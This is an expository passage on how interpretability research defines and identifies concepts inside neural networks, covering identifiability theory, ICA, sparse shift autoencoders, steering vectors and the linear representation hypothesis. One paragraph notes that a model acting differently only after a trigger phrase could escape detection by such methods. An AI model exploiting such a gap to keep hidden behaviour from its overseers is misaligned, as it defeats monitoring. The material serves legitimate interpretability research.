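# What counts as a concept inside a neural network: identifiable latent factors, directions, dictionary features and causal variables

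## Four meanings of "concept" and what it takes for one to be unique

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, using the numbers inside them as well as their behaviour. For every input, each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, from the previous layer's vector. Much of the field consists of claims that these vectors carry concepts, such as that the text is French or that the request is harmful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This definition doesn't specify what must be true of a network for it to have a concept, and researchers work with at least four answers.

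Our example is a language model that reads short opinion pieces. Each piece has a sentiment, from hostile to enthusiastic, and a topic, which we simplify to a single number running from sport to science. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller et al., 2025) uses a richer corpus of this kind. A formal grammar generated its 382,459 training sentences with labels that ordinary text lacks, for sentiment, domain (news, science, fantasy, other), voice and tense. The researchers could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

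In one definition, a concept is a latent factor, an unobserved variable in the process that produced the text. Sentiment and topic are latent factors because the writer's opinion and subject shaped the sentences. Formally, x = g(c), where x is the text, c is the set of latent factors and g is an unknown process. The model has the concept of sentiment if one can read this factor out of its activations separately from the others. Causal representation learning, which studies when such factors are provably recoverable, starts from this definition.

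Many interpretability researchers define concepts by the geometry of the activations, rather than by the origin of the text. For them, a model has the concept of sentiment if the projection of its activation onto some direction v grows as the text becomes more enthusiastic. They usually also require that adding a multiple of v to the activation makes the model's output more enthusiastic. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts in general take this form. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

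Finding a direction this way usually requires choosing the concept beforehand, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation a as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, a ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. The vectors φᵢ are called atoms, and the coefficients αᵢ, most of which are zero, form the code. In this sense of "concept," sentiment is an SAE latent, which is an atom together with the coefficient the encoder assigns it. The dictionary can have many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. This fits the superposition hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions.

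The fourth meaning defines a concept by how the network uses the information. Suppose the task is to decide whether a science magazine should reprint a piece. A simple causal model of that decision has a node for sentiment, a node for topic and a rule that combines them. Sentiment is a causal variable in the network if some part of the network's activation plays the role of the sentiment node, so that replacing that part with its counterpart from another piece has the effect on the decision that the causal model predicts. To find that part, researchers may first need an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activation so that each causal variable has its own coordinates.

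*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a thing in the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Usage varies even when "feature" means the vehicle. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists single neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits. It helps to use "concept" for the content and "direction", "atom" or "causal variable" for whatever is supposed to carry it.

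### Unique up to what?

Suppose two groups analyse the same activations and each reports two coordinates. If one group measures sentiment from −1 to 1 and the other from 0 to 100, the difference doesn't matter. *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colour, which can be written as red-green-blue values or as hue, saturation and brightness without changing the picture. But if one group reports sentiment and topic while the other reports "praise of science" and "praise of sport", they disagree about what the concepts are.

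Identifiability is a statistical notion of uniqueness. It is defined relative to a model class (the explanations under consideration), a body of evidence and a class of permitted transformations. Concepts are identifiable up to those transformations if any two explanations in the model class that fit the evidence equally well differ only by a permitted transformation. Calling a concept unique therefore has a definite meaning only when all three are specified.

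Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, define identifiability for the case where the evidence is the complete distribution of activations, as if one had infinite data. An explanation is a pair M = (Q, K), where Q is the probability distribution of the concepts and K is the map from concepts to activations. Together they imply a distribution of activations, P(M). M is identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if every M′ in the class with P(M′) = P(M) also satisfies M ~ M′. Some explanations in a class can be identifiable while others are not.

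Evidence can also include experiments. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. With texts, variation serves the same purpose as the magnet. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available data, a method that learns from those changes cannot separate them.

Good reconstruction is very weak evidence that a model has found the right coordinates. An encoder r turns an activation a into coordinates and a decoder q turns them back, with error ‖a − q(r(a))‖². For any invertible function t, the encoder t⁻¹∘r and decoder q∘t have exactly the same error, because t and t⁻¹ cancel, however badly t⁻¹ scrambles the coordinates. Narrowing down the coordinates therefore takes further assumptions or evidence, and the resulting guarantees can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest.

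| Ambiguity that remains | How two solutions c and c′ can differ | What they still agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Any bijection | c′ = t(c) for any invertible t | Which inputs have identical coordinates |
| Affine | c′ = Bc + b, with B any invertible matrix | Whether a flat boundary separates two groups of texts |
| Orthogonal | c′ = Rc, with R a rotation or reflection | Distances and angles as well |
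| Blockwise | Each group of coordinates has its own invertible map | Which group holds topic and which holds sentiment |
| Elementwise | Each coordinate has its own rescaling, and the order is free | Which single coordinate holds sentiment |
| Permutation only | The order is free | The numerical values too |

Not every guarantee on the ladder implies the ones below it. A rotation can mix sentiment with topic, which a blockwise guarantee rules out, but a blockwise map can transform a group of coordinates nonlinearly, which no rotation can do. The ladder ranks guarantees by how much they help someone who wants to name a single coordinate. The lower ones are still useful for other purposes. For example, a linear classifier for hostile texts can still work after any affine remixing, because one can adjust its weights to compensate.

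Even the strongest form of uniqueness usually leaves some freedom in the order and sign of the coordinates. For example, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, ask whether a coordinate for an object's horizontal position should run left to right or right to left, and nothing about the images determines the answer.

### A rotation that no data can detect

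Let sentiment s₁ and topic s₂ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and let the activation be a = As for some unknown invertible matrix A. Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

High u means praise of sport, and high v means praise of science. The joint density of s₁ and s₂ is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so u and v are also independent and standard Gaussian. An analyst who prefers u and v can replace A by ARᵀ, where R is the rotation matrix, and get the same activations. More text cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both imply exactly the same distribution of activations.

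The disagreement affects what an intervention erases. Let A be the identity, and take an enthusiastic piece on science with s = (1, 1). An analyst who erases sentiment by setting s₁ to zero leaves the activation at (0, 1). A colleague who mistakes v for sentiment and sets it to zero gets (0, 0), which erases the topic as well.

Now let each factor be either +1 or −1 with equal probability, still independently. There are four cases.

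| Sentiment s₁ | Topic s₂ | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | √2 |
| +1 | −1 | √2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −√2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

In every sample, exactly one of u and v is zero, and each is zero half the time. If they were independent, both would be zero in a quarter of the samples, which never happens. Anyone who requires concepts to be independent can therefore reject u and v. But their covariance is still zero, so a method that uses only covariances, such as principal component analysis, cannot tell the pairs apart.

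Rotating by any angle that is not a multiple of 45 degrees also makes the coordinates dependent, because the first then takes a different value in each of the four cases and so determines the second. The only transformations left are the eight symmetries of a square, which swap the two factors or flip their signs. The four points therefore identify the axes up to these symmetries, whereas the Gaussian cloud is round and looks the same at every angle.

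### The intersection rule

Squires and Ravikumar generalize this reasoning. Suppose two explanations produce the same activations, and let τ be the function that turns the concepts of one into the concepts of the other. This function must turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another. Applying τ and then a permitted map from concepts to activations must also give the same result as another permitted map. The concepts remain ambiguous up to any τ that meets both conditions.

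In symbols, let 𝒬 be the permitted concept distributions and 𝒦 the permitted maps. Write 𝒯(𝒬) for the set of τ that carry some member of 𝒬 to a member of 𝒬, and 𝒯(𝒦) for the set of τ such that K = K′∘τ for some K and K′ in 𝒦. If the maps are noiseless functions g with the same range, 𝒯(𝒦) consists of the compositions g⁻¹∘g′. Then, for a group G of transformations,

𝒯(𝒬) ∩ 𝒯(𝒦) ⊆ G implies that every explanation in the class is identifiable up to G.

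The rule is useful because one can work out the two sets separately. It also shows that an extra assumption is wasted if it removes only transformations that the other set already excludes.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy gave an earlier version of this result in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022), for maps that send different concept values to different outputs and whose noise can be ignored. Squires and Ravikumar extend it to noisy maps, where different explanations can fit the same readings, as a small example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose a reading from the network is "high" for half of all texts and "low" for the other half. One possibility is that half the texts are positive and the reading is always right. Another is that three quarters are positive, positive texts read "high" only two times in three, and negative texts always read "low". Both produce the same even split, but a low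 reading means the text is negative in the first case, while in the second the text is equally likely to be positive or negative. To exclude such pairs, Squires and Ravikumar require all permitted maps to share one well-behaved noise process, such as Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, that acts after an invertible step. They also require the permitted distributions to cover the whole concept space.

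Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method for separating mixed signals, shows the rule at work in three steps.

If the map is linear and loses no information, two such maps can differ by any invertible matrix T, so 𝒯(𝒦) is the set of all invertible matrices. With two concepts, T has four free entries.

If the concepts must also be independent with variance 1, their covariance matrix is the identity I both before and after the transformation, so TTᵀ = I. Only rotations and reflections satisfy this. All of them remain possible as long as the class includes Gaussian concepts, for the reason in the example above. With two concepts, only an angle and a possible reflection remain undetermined.

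The last step is to allow at most one Gaussian concept. By Darmois's theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. So if T spreads a concept over two new coordinates, that concept must be Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix that spreads one concept must spread at least two, which would require two Gaussian concepts. T therefore sends each concept to a single coordinate. Squires and Ravikumar state the result as identifiability up to relabelling, but sign flips also remain possible, because −s₁ has the same variance as s₁ and is Gaussian only if s₁ is. The remaining transformations are the signed permutations, which for two concepts are the eight symmetries of the square.

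This argument depends on the map being linear. If the map can be any smooth nonlinear function, independence no longer determines the factors, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. Sparsity can replace independence, and the same rule then gives a theorem that dictionaries are unique up to order and scale.

### Stable is weaker than correct

Ten training runs may return the same two coordinates, up to order and sign, that still aren't the true factors. Nelson and colleagues distinguish run-to-run stability, which they call statistical identifiability, from recovery of the true factors, which they call structural identifiability. Let f and f′ be the functions that two fully trained runs use to turn inputs into coordinates, and let u(x) be the true factors behind input x. Statistical identifiability means that some permitted transformation h brings f′ within a tolerance ε of f, and structural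 identifiability means that some permitted h brings f within ε of u. Reizinger and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two properties relative and absolute identifiability.

A method that recovers the true concepts is also stable, because if two runs are each within ε of the truth after a rotation, they are within 2ε of each other after a rotation. But a stable method can still recover the wrong concepts, as can happen when concepts are correlated. Let p and q be independent, non-Gaussian variables with variance 1. Let sentiment be p and topic be (p + q)/√2, so that texts about science tend to be more enthusiastic. Linear ICA will return p and q on every run, up to order and sign. Here p is sentiment, but q is only the part of topic that sentiment does not predict, and retraining won't change that. ICA's answer is unique because it assumes independence, but sentiment and topic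 are correlated, so it can't return both.

The theorems of Nelson and colleagues assume more for recovery than for stability. For stability up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), they assume that the network's overall output is the same from run to run and that the later layers stretch or squeeze distances only a little. Both conditions concern the network, although the second is hard to measure. For recovery, they also assume that the network reconstructs its input perfectly, that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process that generated the data nearly preserves distances. The assumptions about the factors and the data-generating process concern the world, so we cannot confirm them by inspecting the network.

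Some researchers doubt that there is one true set of coordinates to recover. Williams and colleagues argue that different decompositions of a network can suit different purposes, as physiology and cell biology do for an organism. Joshi and colleagues treat "true" factors as reference points for stating what the evidence can settle. Neither view solves the problem of the rotated pair, because someone who accepts several decompositions and erases a coordinate in one still needs to know whether the effect would be the same under another admissible decomposition.

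Testing whether a method recovers the true factors requires data whose factors are known. Nelson and colleagues used four such image datasets and scored how far each learned coordinate encodes only one true factor. A plain autoencoder averaged 0.39, and the same autoencoder with ICA applied to its coordinates averaged 0.65. This gain is a best case, because they also used the known factors to choose among training settings. Nobody has a list of the true factors for a language model trained on web text, so repeated training can show that its concepts are stable but not that they are the right ones.

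## Concepts as the factors that generated the data

Causal representation learning treats a concept as a variable that someone could change in the world. Sentiment is one example, because a critic who panned a film could have praised it in an otherwise identical review. The aim is to recover such variables c from the text x = g(c), with only minor ambiguities remaining, such as their order and scale.

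Researchers in this field want a proof that a method recovers these variables before they trust it, because interpretability results that worked at first have later failed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list examples. Edits to a model's stored facts stopped working when the question was paraphrased. Steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour, did not work as intended on new kinds of text. Probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, failed when the inputs changed. Researchers can't foresee such failures from a good benchmark score, but they can check the conditions of a theorem and predict what goes wrong if one of them is false.

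### Why independence is not enough

When the mixing is linear, independence and non-Gaussianity are enough to recover the factors. But no one thinks that writers turn opinions into sentences by a linear map. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that these conditions are not enough for general smooth maps, using a construction that works on almost any data.

Any two measurements x₁ and x₂ with a joint density can be converted into independent coordinates, so finding such coordinates is no evidence that they generated the data. The first coordinate is the percentile of x₁, y₁ = F(x₁), which is uniform between 0 and 1. The second is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁, y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁). Because y₂ is uniform whatever the value of y₁, the two are independent. Starting with x₂ instead gives another independent pair, usually a different one.

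Locatello and colleagues gave a related argument in 2019 that starts from the true factors and scrambles them. Let sentiment c₁ and topic c₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let Φ be the function that turns a standard Gaussian value into its percentile. The scrambling has three steps:

1. Stretch each factor into a Gaussian: nᵢ = Φ⁻¹(cᵢ).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees: m₁ = (n₁ − n₂)/√2 and m₂ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2.
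3. Squeeze the results back: c′ᵢ = Φ(mᵢ).

The rotation leaves a round Gaussian cloud unchanged, as in the earlier example, so c′₁ and c′₂ are again independent and uniform, but each now mixes both concepts. An enthusiastic piece on science with c = (0.9, 0.9) gets c′ = (0.50, 0.97). If only its topic moves to sport, so that c = (0.9, 0.1), both new coordinates change, giving c′ = (0.97, 0.50). If t is the whole map from c to c′, then g∘t⁻¹ produces exactly the same texts from c′ as g does from c. Any other angle works too, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

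Uniform factors aren't Gaussian, so under linear mixing their square-shaped distribution would have revealed the axes. The stretching in step 1, which only a nonlinear model class permits, removes that clue. In terms of the intersection rule, the set of permitted maps is now so large that it excludes nothing that independence allows.

### Evidence that breaks the tie

The usual solution is to collect data in which the factors vary differently from one another. In the earlier Gaussian example, the original factors were sentiment s₁ and topic s₂, and the rotated alternative was u = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

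Suppose we also know which newspaper printed each piece. The newspaper is an auxiliary variable, an observed label that accompanies the data. In a broadsheet, topic and sentiment both have variance 1, and the rotation still can't be detected. In a tabloid, the writers are more extreme, and sentiment has variance 4 while topic still has variance 1. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in the broadsheet and 1.5 in the tabloid. If we require the concepts to be independent within every newspaper, we can now reject u and v.

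An intervention can also help identify the factors. If an editor makes every writer equally enthusiastic and leaves the topics alone, the distribution of s₁ changes and that of s₂ does not, but the distributions of u and v both change. An analyst who assumes that the editor altered only one factor can therefore rule out u and v as the factors.

Time order helps identify the factors when they persist for different lengths of time. Suppose sentiment has a correlation of 0.9 from one sentence to the next, and topic has a correlation of 0.5. The covariance between u in one sentence and v in the next is then (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, whereas s₁ and s₂ don't predict each other.

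Pairs of texts that differ in only a few factors can also distinguish the original coordinates from u and v. If two texts have the same topic but differ by δ in sentiment, only one original coordinate changes, while u and v both change by δ/√2. The original coordinates therefore describe the change more sparsely.

All four remedies need some asymmetry between the factors. If the tabloid doubled both variances, or if sentiment and topic persisted equally long, the data would still not rule out the rotated pair. The analyst also has to assume something about the extra data, for instance that the editor did not change the topics. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that identifiability results typically combine several sources of evidence, such as time order with sparsity, or interventions with restrictions on g.

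### Sparse shift autoencoders

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to identify concepts in language models. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between two activations rather than from the activations themselves, and it does not need labels showing which concepts changed. In one example, the two texts describe round spectacle frames, one pretty, pink and matte, the other ugly, grey and metallic. Each description involves about five concepts, but only three change.

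The method assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, a = Ac. The matrix A may have more columns than rows, because a network may encode more concepts than it has dimensions. In that case, a does not determine c. Taking the difference δᵃ between the activations in a pair makes the problem smaller, because concepts that stay fixed within the pair cancel. This leaves δᵃ = A_V δ_V, where V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, δ_V lists their changes and A_V contains their columns of A.

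An affine encoder r maps the difference δᵃ to one coordinate per concept in V, and an affine decoder q maps the coordinates back. Training minimises the average reconstruction error ‖δᵃ − q(r(δᵃ))‖² subject to a limit on the average number of non-zero coordinates, E‖r(δᵃ)‖₀ ≤ β. Counting non-zero coordinates gives no useful gradient, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of their absolute values.

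Their theorem has four assumptions:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts.
2. The columns of A_V are linearly independent, so there can't be more varying concepts than activation dimensions.
3. The changes span the whole space of varying concepts.
4. The changes are diverse. For each concept k, the pairs in which k stays fixed must between them include changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also have a continuous density.

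Under the first three assumptions, perfect reconstruction identifies the changes up to an invertible matrix. This isn't enough for steering, because each learned vector could still change every concept in V. Adding the fourth assumption and setting β to the true average number of changes makes the changes identifiable up to order and scale, so each column of the decoder is a steering vector for exactly one concept.

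The proof relies on counting non-zero entries. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both, so the average number of changes is 4/3. In the rotated coordinates, every pair has two changes, which exceeds the limit. A milder mixture, with coordinates s₁ and s₁ + s₂, averages 5/3 changes and also exceeds the limit.

In general, a learned coordinate is a weighted sum of concept changes. It is non-zero whenever any concept in the sum changes, since a continuous density gives exact cancellation probability zero. The mixing matrix is invertible, so we can match each concept to a different coordinate that contains it. That coordinate is non-zero at least as often as its concept changes, so to stay within the limit it must be non-zero only then. Assumption 4 guarantees that, for any second concept, there are pairs where the second concept changes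 and the first doesn't. A coordinate containing both would be non-zero in those pairs too and exceed the limit, so each coordinate contains only one concept.

The density condition matters for concepts with two values. If every change in sentiment or topic has size exactly 1, up or down, then one of u and v stays at zero whenever both concepts change, and the rotated coordinates show one change instead of two. If both concepts change in 60% of pairs and only one changes in the rest, the true coordinates average 1.6 changes per pair and the rotated ones 1.4, so choosing the sparser coordinates would select the rotated ones, which are wrong.

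#### When two concepts change together

If sentiment and topic change in exactly the same pairs, the true coordinates always have two changes, and any invertible mixture of them has at most two. The sparsity limit therefore rules out none of these mixtures, and the two concepts are identified only up to an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. If the changes are also proportional, for example if topic always moves twice as far as sentiment, assumption 3 fails too. The differences then lie along a single line, and the only vector that can be learned changes both concepts at once. The theorem can still hold when concepts are statistically dependent, even if every pair changes all but one of the varying concepts, as long as the unchanged concept differs from pair to pair.

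Suppose the dependence is one-sided, so that topic changes only when sentiment does, but sentiment sometimes changes alone. The coordinates s₁ + ks₂ and s₂ are then exactly as sparse as the true ones, for any k. An analyst who reads the first coordinate as sentiment gets a number contaminated by topic. The decoder's vector for that coordinate still changes sentiment alone, but its vector for topic changes both topic and sentiment. This failure of assumption 4 therefore spoils attempts to monitor sentiment and to steer topic.

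#### What the experiments found

Joshi and colleagues measured recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each known concept to one learned coordinate and averages the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. On artificial data with 3, 4 and 10 varying concepts, SSAEs scored 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993, while an affine baseline scored 0.87, 0.84 and 0.77. The researchers designed these data to satisfy the density condition.

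They then used final-layer activations from two openly available language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Some datasets consisted of one or two hundred word pairs, such as the name of an occupation in English and in French. Others came from existing benchmarks for truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and gender in biographies. The comparison included SAEs that other groups had trained on large corpora, and linear probes, which are trained with the concept labels.

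| Concepts that vary | SSAE, Gemma | Pretrained SAE, Gemma | Probe, Gemma | SSAE, Pythia | Pretrained SAE, Pythia | Probe, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender and English–French | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| English–French and English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
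| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The SSAE beats the pretrained SAE in all but one of these comparisons, often narrowly. Its largest lead, on the two correlated language changes in Gemma, almost disappears in Pythia. On the benchmark datasets, the probes do best in every comparison, so labels are still useful when available.

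Most of these datasets are also poor tests of the theorem. When only one concept varies, as in the English–French pairs, linearity alone identifies it up to scale because there is no other concept to mix it with. Only the datasets with two varying concepts test whether sparsity separates them. A switch of language or gender is also close to binary, which is hard to reconcile with the density condition.

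The theorem requires an encoder with exactly one coordinate per varying concept. Nobody knows that number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues made the encoder as wide as the activation in their language-model experiments. In a separate test of this choice, the MCC on the word pairs was 0.99 with the right width and between 0.70 and 0.76 with a larger one. The right β is also unknown, so Joshi and colleagues trained each setting from five random seeds and favoured the settings whose runs agreed best. This agreement shows that a setting gives stable results, but they could still be wrong.

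To test steering, they compared each learned vector with the difference in activations between held-out texts that differ in one concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally produced more accurate vectors. An English–French vector learned from occupations also transferred to household objects, where vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. But wider encoders produced more accurate steering vectors despite their lower MCC, so a high MCC isn't necessary for good steering, at least as measured here.

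Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing texts at random, which makes the data easy to collect. But random texts differ in almost everything, so V would contain nearly every concept that the network encodes, and assumption 2 would require all of these to fit into the activation's dimensions. Using differences was supposed to avoid that requirement. Choosing the pairs carefully keeps V small, but it takes more work than pairing texts at random.

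### Towards the scale of language models

The theorems for SSAEs cover any number of concepts up to the dimension of the activation, but the language experiments vary only one or two. Other attempts to identify concepts in language models trade off the number of concepts, the assumptions and the supervision differently.

An earlier approach allows a nonlinear map but does not try to recover every factor. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a concept as a linear function of an underlying representation z, so the representations of all texts with the same value b of the concept lie on a flat subspace, ⟨a, z⟩ = b. The map from z to the text can be any differentiable function that sends different values of z to different texts. They use a base dataset and several filtered ones, for example mostly enthusiastic pieces or mostly pieces about science.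 The filtering is noisy, and they assume the noise is Gaussian.

This assumption makes the problem solvable. The ratio of a text's probability in a filtered dataset to its probability in the base dataset has a log that is a quadratic function of the concepts used for filtering. Any two explanations of the data must agree on these log-ratios. Combining the log-ratios from several datasets so that the squared terms cancel leaves linear equations for the concepts. For any two concepts, there must also be a dataset that filters on the first but not the second, much as SSAEs need pairs in which one concept changes and another doesn't.

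Under these conditions, n concepts are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, and n + 2 datasets are typically enough. So five concepts need about seven datasets even if the representation has a thousand dimensions, whereas recovering all thousand factors would usually take about a thousand datasets. In simulations with two to four concepts, Rajendran and colleagues obtained an MCC between 0.86 and 0.98.

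Their language-model experiment was much more modest. It covered one concept, truthfulness, in the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA and assumed that pretraining had already undone the nonlinear part, leaving a linear representation, so it hardly tests the theorem. For each question, they computed a steering vector from the differences between true and false answers to similar questions. The practical gain was small. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% when they used a single average vector for all questions.

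*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, uses the model's own behaviour as the extra evidence. For example, a model might read a short biography and predict whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, while its answer for accountants depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, one each for lawyers, painters, male accountants and female accountants. Changing only the gender moves an accountant between the two accountant classes, and other moves between classes require changing only the occupation.

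The main assumption, which generalises this pattern, is that for every concept there are two classes of behaviour such that changing that concept alone can turn one into the other. A second assumption is that the log-probability of each class is linear in the concepts, up to normalisation. Together, these assumptions identify the concepts up to order and scale. A small layer on top of the model is trained to predict the class and to place some examples from different classes so that they differ in only one coordinate.

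In simulations with two or three factors, the method scored an MCC between 0.89 and 0.99. On real biographies with two factors, it scored 0.85 with DistilBERT, 0.79 with Qwen-7B and 0.81 with Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, the two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour scored 0.51. However, Goyal and colleagues generated the behaviour labels from gender and occupation, so their assumption held by construction.

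They then studied real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, using three classes based on how likely the model was to refuse. Harmful, seemingly harmful and harmless prompts lined up along two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. There are no known factors to check this interpretation against, and the axes might have lined up because the training objective rewards that.

Language also has an order, and Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, exploit it. They assume that the activation at token t is a linear mixture of concepts, xₜ = Azₜ. Each concept is in turn a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token and a noise term of its own:

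zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + Mzₜ + εₜ.

Here B_τ contains the influences from τ tokens back, and M contains the influences within a token. The noise terms must be mutually independent, at most one can be Gaussian, and A must have full column rank. The rank condition limits the number of concepts to the dimension of the activation, which rules out the overcomplete dictionaries that make SAEs attractive.

One can recover the noise terms, up to order and sign, from the correlations between tokens and the fact that the noise is non-Gaussian. But one can recover the concepts only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, because if concepts influence one another within a token, a different choice of concepts can generate the same activations with a different M. This is similar to the earlier ICA example, in which the method returned only the part of topic that sentiment didn't predict.

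Song and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring M to be sparse. The concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if each one either influences no other concept at the same token or influences at least one concept that no other concept influences. If concepts influence each other only within separate groups, only the groups are identifiable.

Earlier methods of this kind must compute large matrices of derivatives, so they handle only dozens or hundreds of concepts, too few for work on language models, which requires thousands. The linear model avoids this computation, and Song and colleagues designed their algorithm for the larger scale. They enforce the sparsity conditions in their synthetic tests. On activations from real language models, they report meaningful relations between concepts. They also report that the recovered structures approximately satisfy the sparsity conditions,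 but this is weak evidence that the conditions hold, because training itself pushes the recovered structures to be sparse.

### If language has no true factors

One can accept all of these theorems and still doubt that the factors they assume exist outside artificial data. A program that renders an image has a list of positions and colours, but English prose has no such list, and a writer could not list the factors that generated an essay.

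Human labels don't establish which factors a network uses. Joshi and colleagues point out that a network might represent one labelled concept with a single elementary factor and another, such as truthfulness, with two, and that nothing determines how many factors a label should cover. A method that correctly separated the two factors would then score badly against the single label. The low MCC for refusal could mean that the method failed or that the label covers several things.

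Rajendran and colleagues avoid the question by claiming only that some representation exists in which texts with equal values of a concept lie on a flat subspace, not that z generated the text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply more generally that identifiability is relative to the interactions available to the interpreter. These interactions are whatever variation the interpreter can observe or produce, such as pairs of texts, different corpora or edits to activations. Two sets of concepts that behave alike under all of them are equivalent for the interpreter's purposes. A theorem then establishes which distinctions hold in every admissible description, without establishing that one description is the real one.

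On this reading, independence or sparsity can be a criterion for which coordinates are worth finding, rather than a belief about how writers work. One formulation of ICA already takes this approach, looking for the most independent projections of the data without assuming hidden sources. The resulting coordinates need not correspond to any existing word, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues expect that some will need new names.

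The reply gives the theorems a subject matter, but it also makes their conclusions depend on which variation the data contains. Suppose one laboratory's pairs vary sentiment and topic separately, while another's always vary them together. The first finds two concepts and the second finds a mixture, and neither has made a mistake. A claim that a model "has" the concept of sentiment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variation that revealed it. Some assumptions are also factual claims about the network on any reading. For example, choosing a different perspective can't make activations linear in the concepts.

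The dependence on available variation matters most for concepts that rarely vary. For example, a model might behave differently only after a particular trigger phrase. Unless the phrase appears in just one text of some pair, the concept of the trigger cancels out of every difference. An SSAE could then satisfy all its assumptions and recover every concept in V without representing the trigger at all.

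## Concepts as directions in activation space

A network must somehow encode the distinctions it makes, even if English prose has no true factors, and one can study that encoding directly. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts are directions in activation space. It goes back to early word vectors, in which "king" differed from "queen" in roughly the same way as "man" from "woman". Much of the field now treats it as a working assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

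Lewis Smith (2024), in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent some of the features they use as directions from the strong claim that they represent all of them this way. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one probably false. Finding more directions does little to establish the strong claim, because a search for directions will miss features that take another form. Smith also doubts that a network explicitly represents everything it knows. A chess program might move its knights correctly using circuits and heuristics, with no vector that represents the rule for how they move.

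Lee and colleagues point out that no experiment can refute the weak version, that at least some features have directions. Its defenders can always reply that a feature without a direction isn't one of the features the claim covers.

### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis precise definitions. They work at the last layer, where the model compares its activation a(x) for a text x with an output vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary. The dot product a(x)ᵀγ(y) is the word's score, or logit, and the model's probabilities are

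P(y | x) ∝ exp(a(x)ᵀγ(y)).

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can be changed in isolation. Changing the gender turns "king" into "queen" and "roi" into "reine", while changing the language turns "king" into "roi" and "queen" into "reine". They call gender and language causally separable because each can vary freely while the other stays fixed.

The direction for gender could then be any of three things:

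- the common direction of the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on
- the direction that a linear probe uses to read from a(x) whether the next word will be feminine
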